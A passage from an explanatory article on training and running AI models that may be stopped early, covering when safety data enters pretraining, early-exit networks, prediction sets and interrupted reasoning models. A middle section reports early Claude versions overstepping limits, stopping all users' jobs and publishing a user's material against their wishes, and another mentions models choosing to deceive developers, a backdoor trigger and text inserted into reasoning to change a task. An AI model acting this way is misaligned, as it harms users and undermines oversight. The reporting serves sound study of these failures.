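Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked models with 6.9 billion parameters to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had written no such texts, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that also asked for good conduct, the rate was still 34% without the added texts and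 9% with them. These are multiple-choice answers, so they are weaker evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

### When to add the safety data

If training might stop early, the timing of safety data matters as well as the total amount. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, then started adding the kinds of data that Maini and colleagues had used. They trained another model only on safe text throughout.

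With ordinary text generation, the models that were safest at the end of pretraining were those given safety data starting 20% or 60% of the way through, and the least safe were those trained on safe text alone. When models used the search that avoids warning tags, introducing safety data from the beginning worked best. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, but more data did not always make them safer.

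The training plan that works best for a finished model may work poorly if training stops early. If refusals and rewritten harmful text are added only from 60% of the way through training, no checkpoint from the first 360 billion tokens has been trained on them. Sam and colleagues tested safety only after pretraining had ended, so their results don't cover those checkpoints. Tice and colleagues found that adding their texts only in the last 10% of training captured most of the benefit. This saves a developer from retraining the whole model, but checkpoints from the first 90% of the run also miss the added texts.

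A developer could instead give a checkpoint a short course of safety training before using it, much like the final decay of the learning rate. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tried something close to this with Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. It used a checkpoint taken after about 50 billion tokens of training, and trained one copy on 500 million tokens of safety text and another on the same amount of web text. After identical post-training, the first copy had a refusal score of 69.1 and the second 59.0. Both refused harmless requests about equally often. The paper compared the copies after post-training, so the result doesn't establish that the checkpoint would be safe to use straight after the short course.

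### Measuring safety before training ends

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured the model's behaviour throughout pretraining. An automatic classifier labelled each sentence of the training text as good or bad, and the model learned to write text that fitted the label. The researchers always gave the model the "good" label when using it. They scored it by the average estimated toxicity of 4,096 generated samples.

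The average toxicity score fell steadily during training, with no clear sign of levelling off. By the end it was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for ordinary training. Models that received the labels only for the last half or the last tenth of training did worse. This steady fall is close to what a user of an anytime algorithm would want, but it gives no guarantee for a particular reply. When another model searched for prompts that caused bad output, it kept finding worse prompts through all ten rounds. The models trained were also very small, with 124 million parameters.

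Maini and colleagues published tests that developers could use to monitor safety during pretraining, but the results they report come from after it.

Anthropic staff use unfinished versions of models before training ends, and in 2026 the company tested such versions of Claude Mythos Preview during post-training. For this model, it introduced a 24-hour check before anyone outside a small test group could use it in tools that let it act on its own. About a dozen sets of tests found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the reviewers recommended going ahead.

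The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version published a user's code-related material online against the user's wishes. Anthropic explains that its tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks, that the worst behaviours were rare, and that the short window encouraged testers to focus on obvious failures.

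All the severe incidents involved versions that had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training. Even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier finished model, but they posed a greater risk because they were more capable and staff gave them more freedom. A developer who compared only how often each model misbehaved would have preferred the unfinished versions. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with more tests inside the tools its staff use.

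## Neural networks with early exits

A training run that stops early can leave a usable model, but that model usually has to finish its full computation to produce an answer. A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new features from earlier ones. Only the end of the network turns features into an answer, so an image classifier stopped halfway has not yet produced a label.

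Early work on learned anytime predictors combined many small models. SpeedBoost (Grubb and Bagnell, 2012) selects simple predictors one after another, so the combination gives a rough prediction quickly and improves it if there is time. An early-exit network can also give a rough prediction early and a better one later, but it is a single large network with extra classifiers, called exits, at several depths. Each exit uses the features computed so far to assign a probability to every class.

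Developers usually train all the exits together. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, minimise a weighted sum of the exits' losses. For one image and *M* exits, the sum is

*w*₁ × (−log *p*₁) + *w*₂ × (−log *p*₂) + … + *w*_M × (−log *p*_M),

where *p*ₘ is the probability that exit *m* gives to the true class, and *w*ₘ is the weight of that exit.

A developer can also freeze a trained network and train only the added exits. This is quicker and leaves the final answers unchanged, but the exits are weaker because the frozen layers were not trained to support them. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (*Shallow-Deep Networks*, 2018) compared the two methods on a network that was right on 58.6% of test images. Its best added exit was right on 59.3% when they trained only the exits, and on 63.1% when they trained everything together.

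### What MSDNet changed

*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why exits work poorly in many standard networks. The first layers compute fine details such as edges, but a classifier needs coarse features that summarise large parts of the image, and standard networks compute those late. Early exits can also make later ones less accurate, because training adapts the early layers to the nearest exit and may destroy information that deeper layers need. Adding a single exit to a ResNet, a common type of image network, lowered the accuracy of its final answer by up to 7%.

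Huang and colleagues designed a multi-scale dense network, MSDNet, that computes fine and coarse features from the first layer onwards, and every exit uses the coarse ones. Each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, so a deep layer can bypass features that mainly serve an early exit. The researchers weighted all the exits equally in training.

"Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification" compares MSDNet with a series of separate networks, run from smallest to largest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, MSDNet was about 4% to 8% more accurate with a budget of 1 to 3 billion operations. On a smaller dataset, the separate networks did equally well at very low budgets, because the first of them was trained for that budget. The separate networks became less accurate than MSDNet once a second network had to start again from the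 raw image.

### Who decides when to stop

At each exit, BranchyNet computes the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. If the entropy is below a threshold, the network stops and returns its label. In one test with two added exits, 66% of images left at the first exit, 25% at the second and 9% at the end. The network ran 2.4 times as fast as the original network on a graphics processor and was slightly more accurate (79.2% against 78.4%).

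*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, some entropy threshold makes every early answer correct, and that every image leaves at or before a certain exit, no matter how deep the network is. The proof applies only to a given set of images, so it does not guarantee correct answers on new ones.

In the setting that Huang and colleagues call anytime prediction, an outside event at an unknown moment forces the network to return its latest answer. This affects how reliable an early answer is. BranchyNet stops at the first exit only when the image has passed a confidence test, but an outside event may stop the network there on an image that the test would have sent on to deeper layers.

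Many real devices fall between these two cases, because the deadline is known but the running speed is not. *UniExit* (Guan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor's current state to predict how long it will take to reach the next exit. It continues if that time plus a safety margin fits before the deadline, and otherwise answers at the current exit. It met over 95% of deadlines when running one model at a time. To save computation, it skips the classifiers at the exits it passes, so it may have no label ready if the deadline is moved earlier. This makes it closer to a contract algorithm than to an interruptible one.

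A network that may be interrupted at any moment has to spend compute on the classifiers at its exits. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), a paper on finding objects in images, treats the choice of exits and the order of the layers as a path through a graph. The path's weight reflects the quality of the answers over the whole run.

### Better on average, worse on many images

In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023), Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues tested whether more computation improves the answer for each image. They ran an MSDNet with seven exits on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes with 10,000 test images.

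Accuracy and the average probability of the true class rose at every exit. But for about 25% of the images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. The network classified about 30% of the images correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one. For one image, the probability of the true class was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last.

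This is the difference between marginal and conditional monotonicity. Let *p*ₘ(*x*) be the probability that exit *m* gives to the true class of image *x*:

- Marginal monotonicity means that the average of *p*ₘ(*x*) over all images never falls from one exit to the next.
- Conditional monotonicity means that *p*ₘ(*x*) ≤ *p*ₘ₊₁(*x*) for every image *x* and every exit *m*.

Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, but MSDNet has only marginal monotonicity, because its later exits improve on some images by more than they get worse on others. Marginal monotonicity is still useful, and *Fast yet Safe* (2024) assumes it to control the average error of early exits. However, controlling the average error does not rule out a serious error on a single image, such as a car misreading a pedestrian.

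The usual training loss does not penalize these falls. If the exits are weighted equally, an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.4 at the first exit and 0.8 at the second adds as much to the loss as one that gets 0.8 and then 0.4.

Kaya and colleagues had already found the same problem and named it overthinking. One of their networks gave the right final answer for 59% of test images, but at least one exit was right for 75%. Across their experiments, up to half of a network's errors followed a correct answer at an earlier exit. They suggest that later layers sometimes pick up misleading details. In one photograph, the first exit recognised a banana from its overall shape, but the peeled top led the final classifier to label it "ice cream".

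They also tested a network that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth of its six added exits was right 87% of the time, but the final answer was right only 12% of the time. Stopping at the first exit with enough confidence raised accuracy to 84%. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, in which reasoning models reach a correct answer and then lose it.

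### Keeping the most confident answer

A program that can measure the quality of its answers can keep the best one, but a classifier cannot check its labels against the truth. In place of a quality measure, Jazbec and colleagues used the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. At each exit, their caching method replaces the stored answer only if the new one has higher confidence.

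This made-up example has three classes and three exits, and the image shows a dog. Each exit gives every class a score. An ordinary network turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

| Exit | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Dog, 67% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Fox, 87% |
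| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Dog, 72% |

Caching returns "dog" at the first exit and "fox" at the second. At the third it keeps "fox", because the third exit's confidence of 72% is lower than the second's 87%. The confidence of the returned answer never falls, but the answer gets worse at the second exit and is still wrong at the third.

Caching works if confidence ranks the exits' answers correctly, but it may not. Kaya and colleagues found that when a later exit replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, confidence in the correct answer averaged about 0.3, against 0.6 for other correct answers. Caching is therefore likely to discard these low-confidence correct answers.

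### Ruling out classes for good

The other repair by Jazbec and colleagues combines all the exits so far. In the hard version, each exit gives a class 1 if the class's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method multiplies these numbers over the exits, so a single 0 removes a class permanently. The remaining classes share the probability equally.

With a threshold of 0, the first exit in the example accepts all three classes, so "dog" has a probability of 1/3. The second rejects "cat", which raises "dog" to 1/2. The third accepts "cat", but "cat" stays excluded because the second exit rejected it. The third also rejects "fox", which raises "dog" to 1.

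The proof of conditional monotonicity assumes that every exit accepts the true class:

1. The product for the true class is then 1 at every exit.
2. Let *Z*ₘ be the number of classes that the first *m* exits have all accepted. Another exit can remove classes from this group but never add any, so *Z*ₘ₊₁ ≤ *Z*ₘ.
3. The probability of the true class is 1/*Z*ₘ, so it never falls.

Nobody can check the assumption while the network runs, because that would require knowing the true class. If a single exit wrongly rejects the true class, the probability of that class drops to zero. The guarantee also does little to ensure accuracy. At the first exit in the example, the network has to guess among three equally likely classes. With 100 classes, many usually remain at the early exits, so the answers there are close to random guesses.

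Jazbec and colleagues therefore recommend a softer version. It multiplies the scores themselves, counting negative scores as zero, and gives later exits more weight. If *f*ᵢ(*y*) is the score of class *y* at exit *i*, the probability of *y* at exit *m* is proportional to

max(*f*₁(*y*), 0)^(1/*M*) × max(*f*₂(*y*), 0)^(2/*M*) × … × max(*f*ₘ(*y*), 0)^(*m*/*M*).

This keeps the ranking among the remaining classes, but the proof no longer holds, because a wrong class can gain on the true one. The table shows the probability of "dog" under each method:

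| Exit | Ordinary | Caching | Hard product | Soft product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The soft product still falls at the second exit, where it also chooses "fox", but the fall is much smaller than the ordinary network's.

Sometimes the exits together reject every class. If the second exit had given "dog" a score of −1, only "fox" would have remained, and the third exit would then have rejected "fox" too. The soft version then returns the current exit's ordinary answer, here "dog" at 72%, so a class that was rejected earlier can come back.

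A developer can add the soft product to a trained network with about three lines of code. It kept average accuracy about the same and improved it for MSDNet on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the probability of the true class never fell by more than 0.01 for any test image, with any of the three types of network they report. The results for correct labels were less complete. These are the figures for MSDNet on CIFAR-100:

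| Method | Correct at one exit, wrong at a later one | Wrong at every exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2% | 12.6% |
| Caching | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Soft product | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Both repairs prevent many losses of correct labels, but part of the improvement comes from images that the network now never classifies correctly. Even on ImageNet, the soft product lost a correct label on 6.5% of images. The true class can keep its probability and still stop being the top prediction if another class's probability rises above it.

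The soft product works less well with few classes, and Jazbec and colleagues recommend caching instead when there are fewer than five. The soft product also gives probabilities that are too low at the early exits. The original MSDNet did better at most computing budgets when the network chose its own stopping point, so they suggest using the product only when the environment determines when to stop.

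### Training exits to improve on each other

Developers can also add training penalties that make these falls rarer but do not rule them out. *Does per-frame early exit pay?* (2026) studies a network that removes noise from speech, in which some deeper exits did worse than the ones before them. To fix this, the paper retrains only the exits, with a penalty whenever going one exit deeper increases the error on a short slice of sound. It does this before testing any stopping rule, because a rule could otherwise seem effective merely by avoiding the harmful exits. Guan and colleagues also train their image networks to reduce label changes and losses of confidence between exits.

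Better confidence estimates alone do not solve the problem either. An exit is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) show that a network can have calibrated exits without improving from one to the next. Each exit sorts images into groups that get the same prediction. If both exits are calibrated and the later one only splits the earlier one's groups, the average error within each earlier group cannot rise. Kubaty and colleagues offer no way to train a network to meet this condition, and say that checking it would be nearly impossible for complex inputs such as images.

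Even if this condition held, some images could get worse predictions at a later exit. Suppose the first exit gives each of 100 images a 70% chance of showing a dog, and 70 of them do. The second exit gives 60 of the images a 90% chance and the other 40 a 40% chance, and both figures are accurate. The predictions are better on average, but 16 of those 40 images show dogs, and for each of these the probability of the true class has fallen from 70% to 40%.

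### Prediction sets that only shrink

A network can return a set of possible labels instead of one. A 95% prediction set should contain the true label 95% of the time, and a small set means the network is fairly certain. Conformal prediction, a standard way to build such sets, uses labelled examples to choose the minimum probability a label needs to enter the set.

If a developer builds the prediction set separately at each exit, a label can leave the set and return later. A system may act at the second exit because "pedestrian" is no longer in the set, and the label may then return at the third. Permanently removing every label that leaves the set prevents this, but a mistake at any exit then excludes the true label from all later sets, so they contain it less often than intended.

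In *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023) adapted confidence sequences, a statistical tool for checking results repeatedly as data arrive, to early-exit networks. At each exit, the method takes a label's average probability over many plausible versions of that exit and divides it by the label's probability under one version drawn at random. It multiplies these ratios from exit to exit and, for a 95% prediction set, drops the label when the product exceeds 20. If the ratio is 3 at each exit, the product goes from 3 to 9 to 27, and the method drops the label at the third exit.

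In an ideal form of the method, the true label stays in the set at every exit with at least 95% probability. This form requires the random draw to come from a model already trained on the new image's true label, which is unknown at prediction time. The usable form draws from the model without that extra training example. This adds little error if one more example would hardly change the model, which is likely when there is a lot of training data and the input resembles it.

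For unfamiliar inputs, the set often becomes empty, which serves as a warning, but before then it may be small and look like a confident answer. In the image tests, the sets were nested and usually contained the true label, but they were up to about twice as large as ordinary ones.

Habib and Shihab (2026) obtain an exact guarantee with a simpler method in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*. They first show why separate sets are unsafe when the network chooses its exit. Suppose each of five exits misses the true label on 5% of images, and no two exits miss on the same image. If each exit returns a single wrong label when it misses and a larger set otherwise, a rule that stops at the first single label will be wrong on 25% of images.

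Their method works like this:

1. At each exit, give every label a score that is high when its probability is low, and record the label's highest score so far.
2. On labelled examples, find the true label's highest score over all the exits. For a 90% guarantee, set a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, return all the labels whose highest score so far is within the threshold.

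A label's highest score so far can only rise, so a label that leaves the set never returns. Every earlier set therefore contains the final one, which includes the true label with at least 90% probability. The guarantee holds at any exit, whether the network or the environment chooses it, as long as the choice does not depend on the true label. It also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the labelled examples. The probability is an average over inputs, so the set may miss the true label more often for some kinds of image.

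The hard product also keeps only the classes that pass a threshold at every exit, but its proof requires the true class to be one of them. Habib and Shihab choose the threshold so that the true class is kept with a known probability.

They tested the method on text classification, aiming for sets that contain the true label 90% of the time. Separate sets at each exit contained it 81.4% of the time. The new method's sets contained it 90.1% of the time, with an average of 1.41 labels per set, compared with 91.1% and 1.54 labels for the earlier nested sets. Another recent method did as well as the new one on this task, and they see the new method's main advantage when a network has many exits and there are few labelled examples.

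The method did badly with language models that choose the next token from a full vocabulary. The sets contained between 7,162 and 9,620 tokens on average, and almost every input had to go through the whole network.

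## Reasoning models cut off before they finish

An early-exit network stops partway through its layers. A reasoning model runs through its layers again for each token it writes, so someone who wants an answer sooner can stop it between tokens, before it finishes reasoning. The reasoning so far may contain the right answer, half a calculation or an approach that was going to fail, and the model still has to turn it into a reply.

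### Budget forcing

Many reasoning models write a special marker at the end of their reasoning and then write the answer for the user. The software that runs the model can insert this marker itself. Muennighoff and colleagues described this technique, budget forcing, in 2025. The version in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) works like this:

1. The software counts the tokens as the model writes them.
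2. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the software adds the end-of-thinking marker.
3. The software then adds the words "Final Answer:", and the model continues from there.

To avoid stopping mid-sentence, the software described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, waits for the next line break after the limit before ending the reasoning. If none comes within 500 tokens, it forces the end marker. A limit of 4,000 tokens can therefore allow up to 4,500 tokens of reasoning, plus the answer.

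Budget forcing usually ensures that there is an answer, but someone still has to choose the budget. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) applies it to models that often fail to stop once pruning has removed some of their weights. The limit is 16,384 tokens for problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 8,192 for an easier set. In practice, the paper points out, nobody knows how hard a user's question is, so it is hard to choose a suitable limit.

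When the token budget is small, it may be better to skip the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* tests this by filling the reasoning section with a statement that the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to writing a solution. This gave better accuracy for the tokens used than reasoning with budget forcing. The advantage resembles that of a contract algorithm, because a model stopped without warning may have used its tokens on the start of a much longer solution.

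### Counting unfinished answers as wrong

Many tests count a response that reaches the limit as wrong, rather than forcing an answer. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026) used this rule with a limit of 34,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, scored 66.5% on the paper's set of 200 maths problems. It reached the limit on 32% of them, and 97.8% of the answers it finished were right, so almost all its errors were unfinished responses.

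Mia and Amini note that accuracy measured this way depends on both whether the model finishes and whether its answer is correct. When they changed the model to reason more briefly, its score rose to 76.0%, although its accuracy on finished responses fell to 95.0%. Neither figure shows what the model would have scored with unlimited time, since the problems it finished were probably easier.

This scoring rule treats a reasoning model like the one-shot classifier in the first section, which produces nothing usable until it finishes. That is fair if the user would get no answer at the deadline, but a model forced to answer early is often right. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut completed reasoning short and asked the model to answer from the part that was left. With the first 75% of the reasoning, the model kept over 90% of its originally correct answers. With half it kept about three-quarters,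 and with a quarter it kept nearly half.

A forced answer can also be wrong when the model would have reached the right one by continuing. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, kept the first 10% of the reasoning, then forced an answer of at most 64 tokens. They also let the model continue freely from the same point eight times. With Qwen3-32B on 500 maths problems, the forced answer was right on 34% of the problems, while at least six of the eight free continuations were right on 70% of the problems. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50.

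Wang and Zhu argue that the model "knows" the answer before it can state it. But the free continuations include more reasoning, and the same model solves 82% of these problems when it starts from the beginning, so the continuations' success doesn't show that the first 10% already contained the answer. Someone with a deadline can't wait for eight continuations to finish, so the 34% is more useful to them. The gap was below 5 percentage points by the time the model had written 70% of its reasoning.

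### How to test an interruption

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of interruption. A hard interrupt ends the reasoning at once. A soft interrupt is an instruction to hurry, after which the model can keep reasoning. An update changes the problem while the model is working on it.

For each problem, they first let the model finish its reasoning, which has some length *T*. They then kept only a fraction *X* of it, inserted an interruption *i*, and let the model continue. Their accuracy function is

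*A*ᵢ(*X*) = the probability that the final answer is right, given a cut at *X* and interruption *i*.

This is a performance profile that uses the fraction of reasoning completed instead of running time. They interrupted the model after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its reasoning, and also counted how many tokens it wrote after each interruption.

The main tests used three open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Further tests covered larger and smaller versions of the first two, along with models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families. There were four sets of problems:

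- 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K;
- the 500 harder maths problems of MATH-500;
- the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with 16 runs per problem;
- programming problems from LiveCodeBench, released after 1 October 2024.

### Hard interrupts: the answer gets longer

Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had done before a hard interrupt. The main exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on some AIME and programming tests when interrupted than when it finished. Like other average profiles, *A*(*X*) can hide cases where the model reaches a correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. The next section discusses these cases.

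When their reasoning was cut off early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, the models sometimes gave answers ten times as long as usual because they continued reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

Suppose a model normally reasons for 10,000 tokens and then writes a 500-token answer. A user stops the reasoning after 1,000 tokens, and leakage makes the answer ten times as long. The user waits for 5,000 more tokens instead of 500 and probably misses the deadline. But in *A*(0.1), the answer still counts as the result of only 10% of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary graphs of accuracy against thinking tokens have the same flaw, since they are based on the assumption that the length of the answer hardly matters.

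They also tried a stricter interrupt that starts the answer in its required format, such as the box that normally holds the result of a maths problem. This made the maths answers shorter but less accurate. It made little difference in programming, because models can reason in code comments, which don't affect how the program runs. Comments such as "So I'm stuck again" took up dozens of lines in one program.

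Starting the answer box doesn't always prevent leakage in maths either. In one puzzle, Caroline is three times older than Ben, and Ben is two times older than Chris, who is 4. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B was interrupted near the start, it put 12 in the box. It then worked through the problem step by step and put 24 in a second box, so a user who took the first answer would have got one that the model's own working contradicts.

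Leakage occurs even when the cut doesn't split a sentence. Qwen3-8B behaved much the same on the maths problems when the cut came at the end of a paragraph. Asking it to reason in very short notes didn't prevent leakage either. After a cut at 30%, its answers were still 1.38 times their usual length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, which compares ten methods for stopping early, also found signs of continued reasoning after forced stops. In some cases the answer was correct but the reasoning before the cut did not justify it well.

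### Soft interrupts: some models stop at once

For a soft interrupt, Wu and colleagues added a few sentences to the model's reasoning, written as if by the model, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that it would finish promptly. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS then generally wrote less, while Magistral's output changed little in length. When the request came 90% of the way through the reasoning, some models wrote more than they would have uninterrupted, because they used tokens responding to it.

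On the easier problems, accuracy stayed close to normal. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it sometimes fell by up to 30%, mostly because the model stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count a case when the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. Their own reading of 50 cases agreed with this rule 90% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B did this:

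| Request arrives after | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

A larger model was not safer. GPT-OSS-120B had a panic rate of 52.8%, against 30.7% for the 20B model in the same comparison.

In one example, a lottery player picks 4 numbers out of 10, and the task is to find the chance that she has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Before the request to hurry, GPT-OSS had correctly worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. Only one draw wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115. After the request, the model stopped reasoning, wrote out the correct fractions again, and simplified them to 1/105. Its partial result was enough to get the right answer, but it made a mistake in the final step, which would have taken only a few more tokens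 to check.

### Updates: the model may reject the new information

To test updates, Wu and colleagues altered the original problems and later supplied a correction that restored them. In one case, the model is first asked to find the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and changes the goal to the largest perimeter. GPT-5 drafted these changes, and the researchers checked every one.

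Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. Often the model's reasoning text expressed doubt that the update was correct and continued with the old problem, even though the instructions mentioned possible updates. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. At the 30% cut, it accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates, though GPT-OSS showed little of it.

Adding a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that the update came from the user, solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 but helped less on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Models usually used fewer tokens in total, including those used before the update, than if they had started again. The added sentences don't verify that the update is genuine, so the software has to check this first. Otherwise, anyone who can insert text into the reasoning could use the same method to change the task.

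Anytime Dynamic A∗ can repair its recorded costs when the map changes, but a reasoning model has no record of which conclusions depend on which facts, so it has to reread its own text to find the affected steps. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that smaller models browsing the web as agents have similar trouble with late updates. A later section covers these agents' interrupted actions.

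### Fractions of a trace and real deadlines

Wu and colleagues' main results are hard to apply to a real deadline because they cut the reasoning at fractions of its full length, which is known only after the model has finished. Suppose one problem needs 2,000 tokens and another needs 20,000. *A*(0.3) combines the answer after 600 tokens on the first with the answer after 6,000 on the second. A user with a limit of 3,000 tokens would get a finished answer to the first problem and only 15% of the reasoning on the second.

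Wu and colleagues therefore regrouped their AIME results by the full length of the reasoning. With the three main models, hard interrupts had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest reasoning. On problems of medium length, earlier cuts lowered accuracy. On those with the longest reasoning, accuracy was already low without an interruption, so interrupting could not lower it much further.

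In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of seven models at fixed token counts, up to 1,600 for AIME and science questions and up to 800 for trip planning. They then asked each model for an answer based on the partial text. A trip plan can be partly right. Its score is the share of requirements it meets, such as the number of cities and the days in each, which a simple program can check.

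In their results, accuracy doesn't always rise with more reasoning. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9% across all the budgets but scored only 32.0% at the largest, so accuracy must have fallen at some point as the budget grew. These tests cover only the first 1,600 tokens and ask for the answer in a new prompt, so they don't directly contradict the results from Wu and colleagues. But they show that even if accuracy rises with more reasoning under one method of interruption, it may not under another.

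Zhang and colleagues summarise each curve with an Anytime Index, which is the area under the curve after each score is replaced with the best score so far. If accuracy goes from 60% to 70% and then 50%, the index uses 60%, 70% and 70%. This suits a user who has measured the curve beforehand and stops at the best budget, but it hides the accuracy lost by a user who lets the model run until the deadline. For trip plans, a system could do better by checking each plan against the requirements and keeping the best.

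There is also little direct evidence about closed models, because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into the hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues instead turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write its thinking in the visible reply. They again found leakage, panic and self-doubt. But the model is much less capable in this mode, and they warn that the result doesn't test its normal reasoning.

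### Training with random budgets

Developers can train a model to handle having its reasoning cut off. NVIDIA trained Nemotron Nano 2 on examples that stopped the reasoning abruptly after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but kept the original final answer. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* reports that this made the model more robust to different budgets. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company also trained the later Nemotron 3 models to work with a thinking budget, but Wu and colleagues still found both leakage and panic in Nemotron-3-Nano.

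AnytimeReasoner, from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, instead rewards the model for being ready to answer at several points. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model receives a question *x*, writes its reasoning *z* and then gives an answer *y*. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to increase the expected reward,

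*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)].

Only the final answer counts, and training often treats reasoning that exceeds the limit as a failure. Qi and colleagues consider this impractical for online services, which need a valid answer even when the reasoning is incomplete.

Their method draws the thinking budget at random. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ be the possible budgets, in increasing order, and *P*ⱼ the probability of drawing *b*ⱼ. Let *r*ⱼ be the chance of a right answer if the model has to answer from the first *b*ⱼ tokens of its reasoning. The random draw doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the expected reward for one piece of reasoning is the weighted average of these chances. Averaging over questions and over the reasoning the model might write gives the objective:

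*J*_anytime = E[*P*₁*r*₁ + *P*₂*r*₂ + … + *P*ₘ*r*ₘ].

Here are three made-up pieces of reasoning, with 1 for a right forced answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column assumes all four budgets are equally likely.

| Reasoning | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Ordinary reward | Anytime reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer early | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Finds it late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
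| Finds it, then loses it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training gives equal reward for reaching the right answer early or late, as long as the model keeps it to the end, while the anytime objective favours reaching it early. But the anytime objective can also give more reward for finding the right answer early and later dropping it than for finding it late and keeping it, so a model can score well without keeping every right answer it finds.

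The extra scores also show which part of the reasoning helped. In the first row, the useful step came between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Training credits each token only with the scores at later cut points, minus a baseline that depends partly on earlier scores. Text written after the answer is already right therefore earns little credit, which encourages shorter reasoning without a separate length penalty.

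Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems, using the four budgets in the table. For each question, it wrote eight pieces of reasoning and gave four short answers at every cut. They limited each answer to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for leaked reasoning. The comparison was GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards only the final answer. This table gives average accuracy over five sets of maths problems:

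| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, thinking rewarded only at 8,000 | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, four equally likely budgets | 52.5% | 46.0% |

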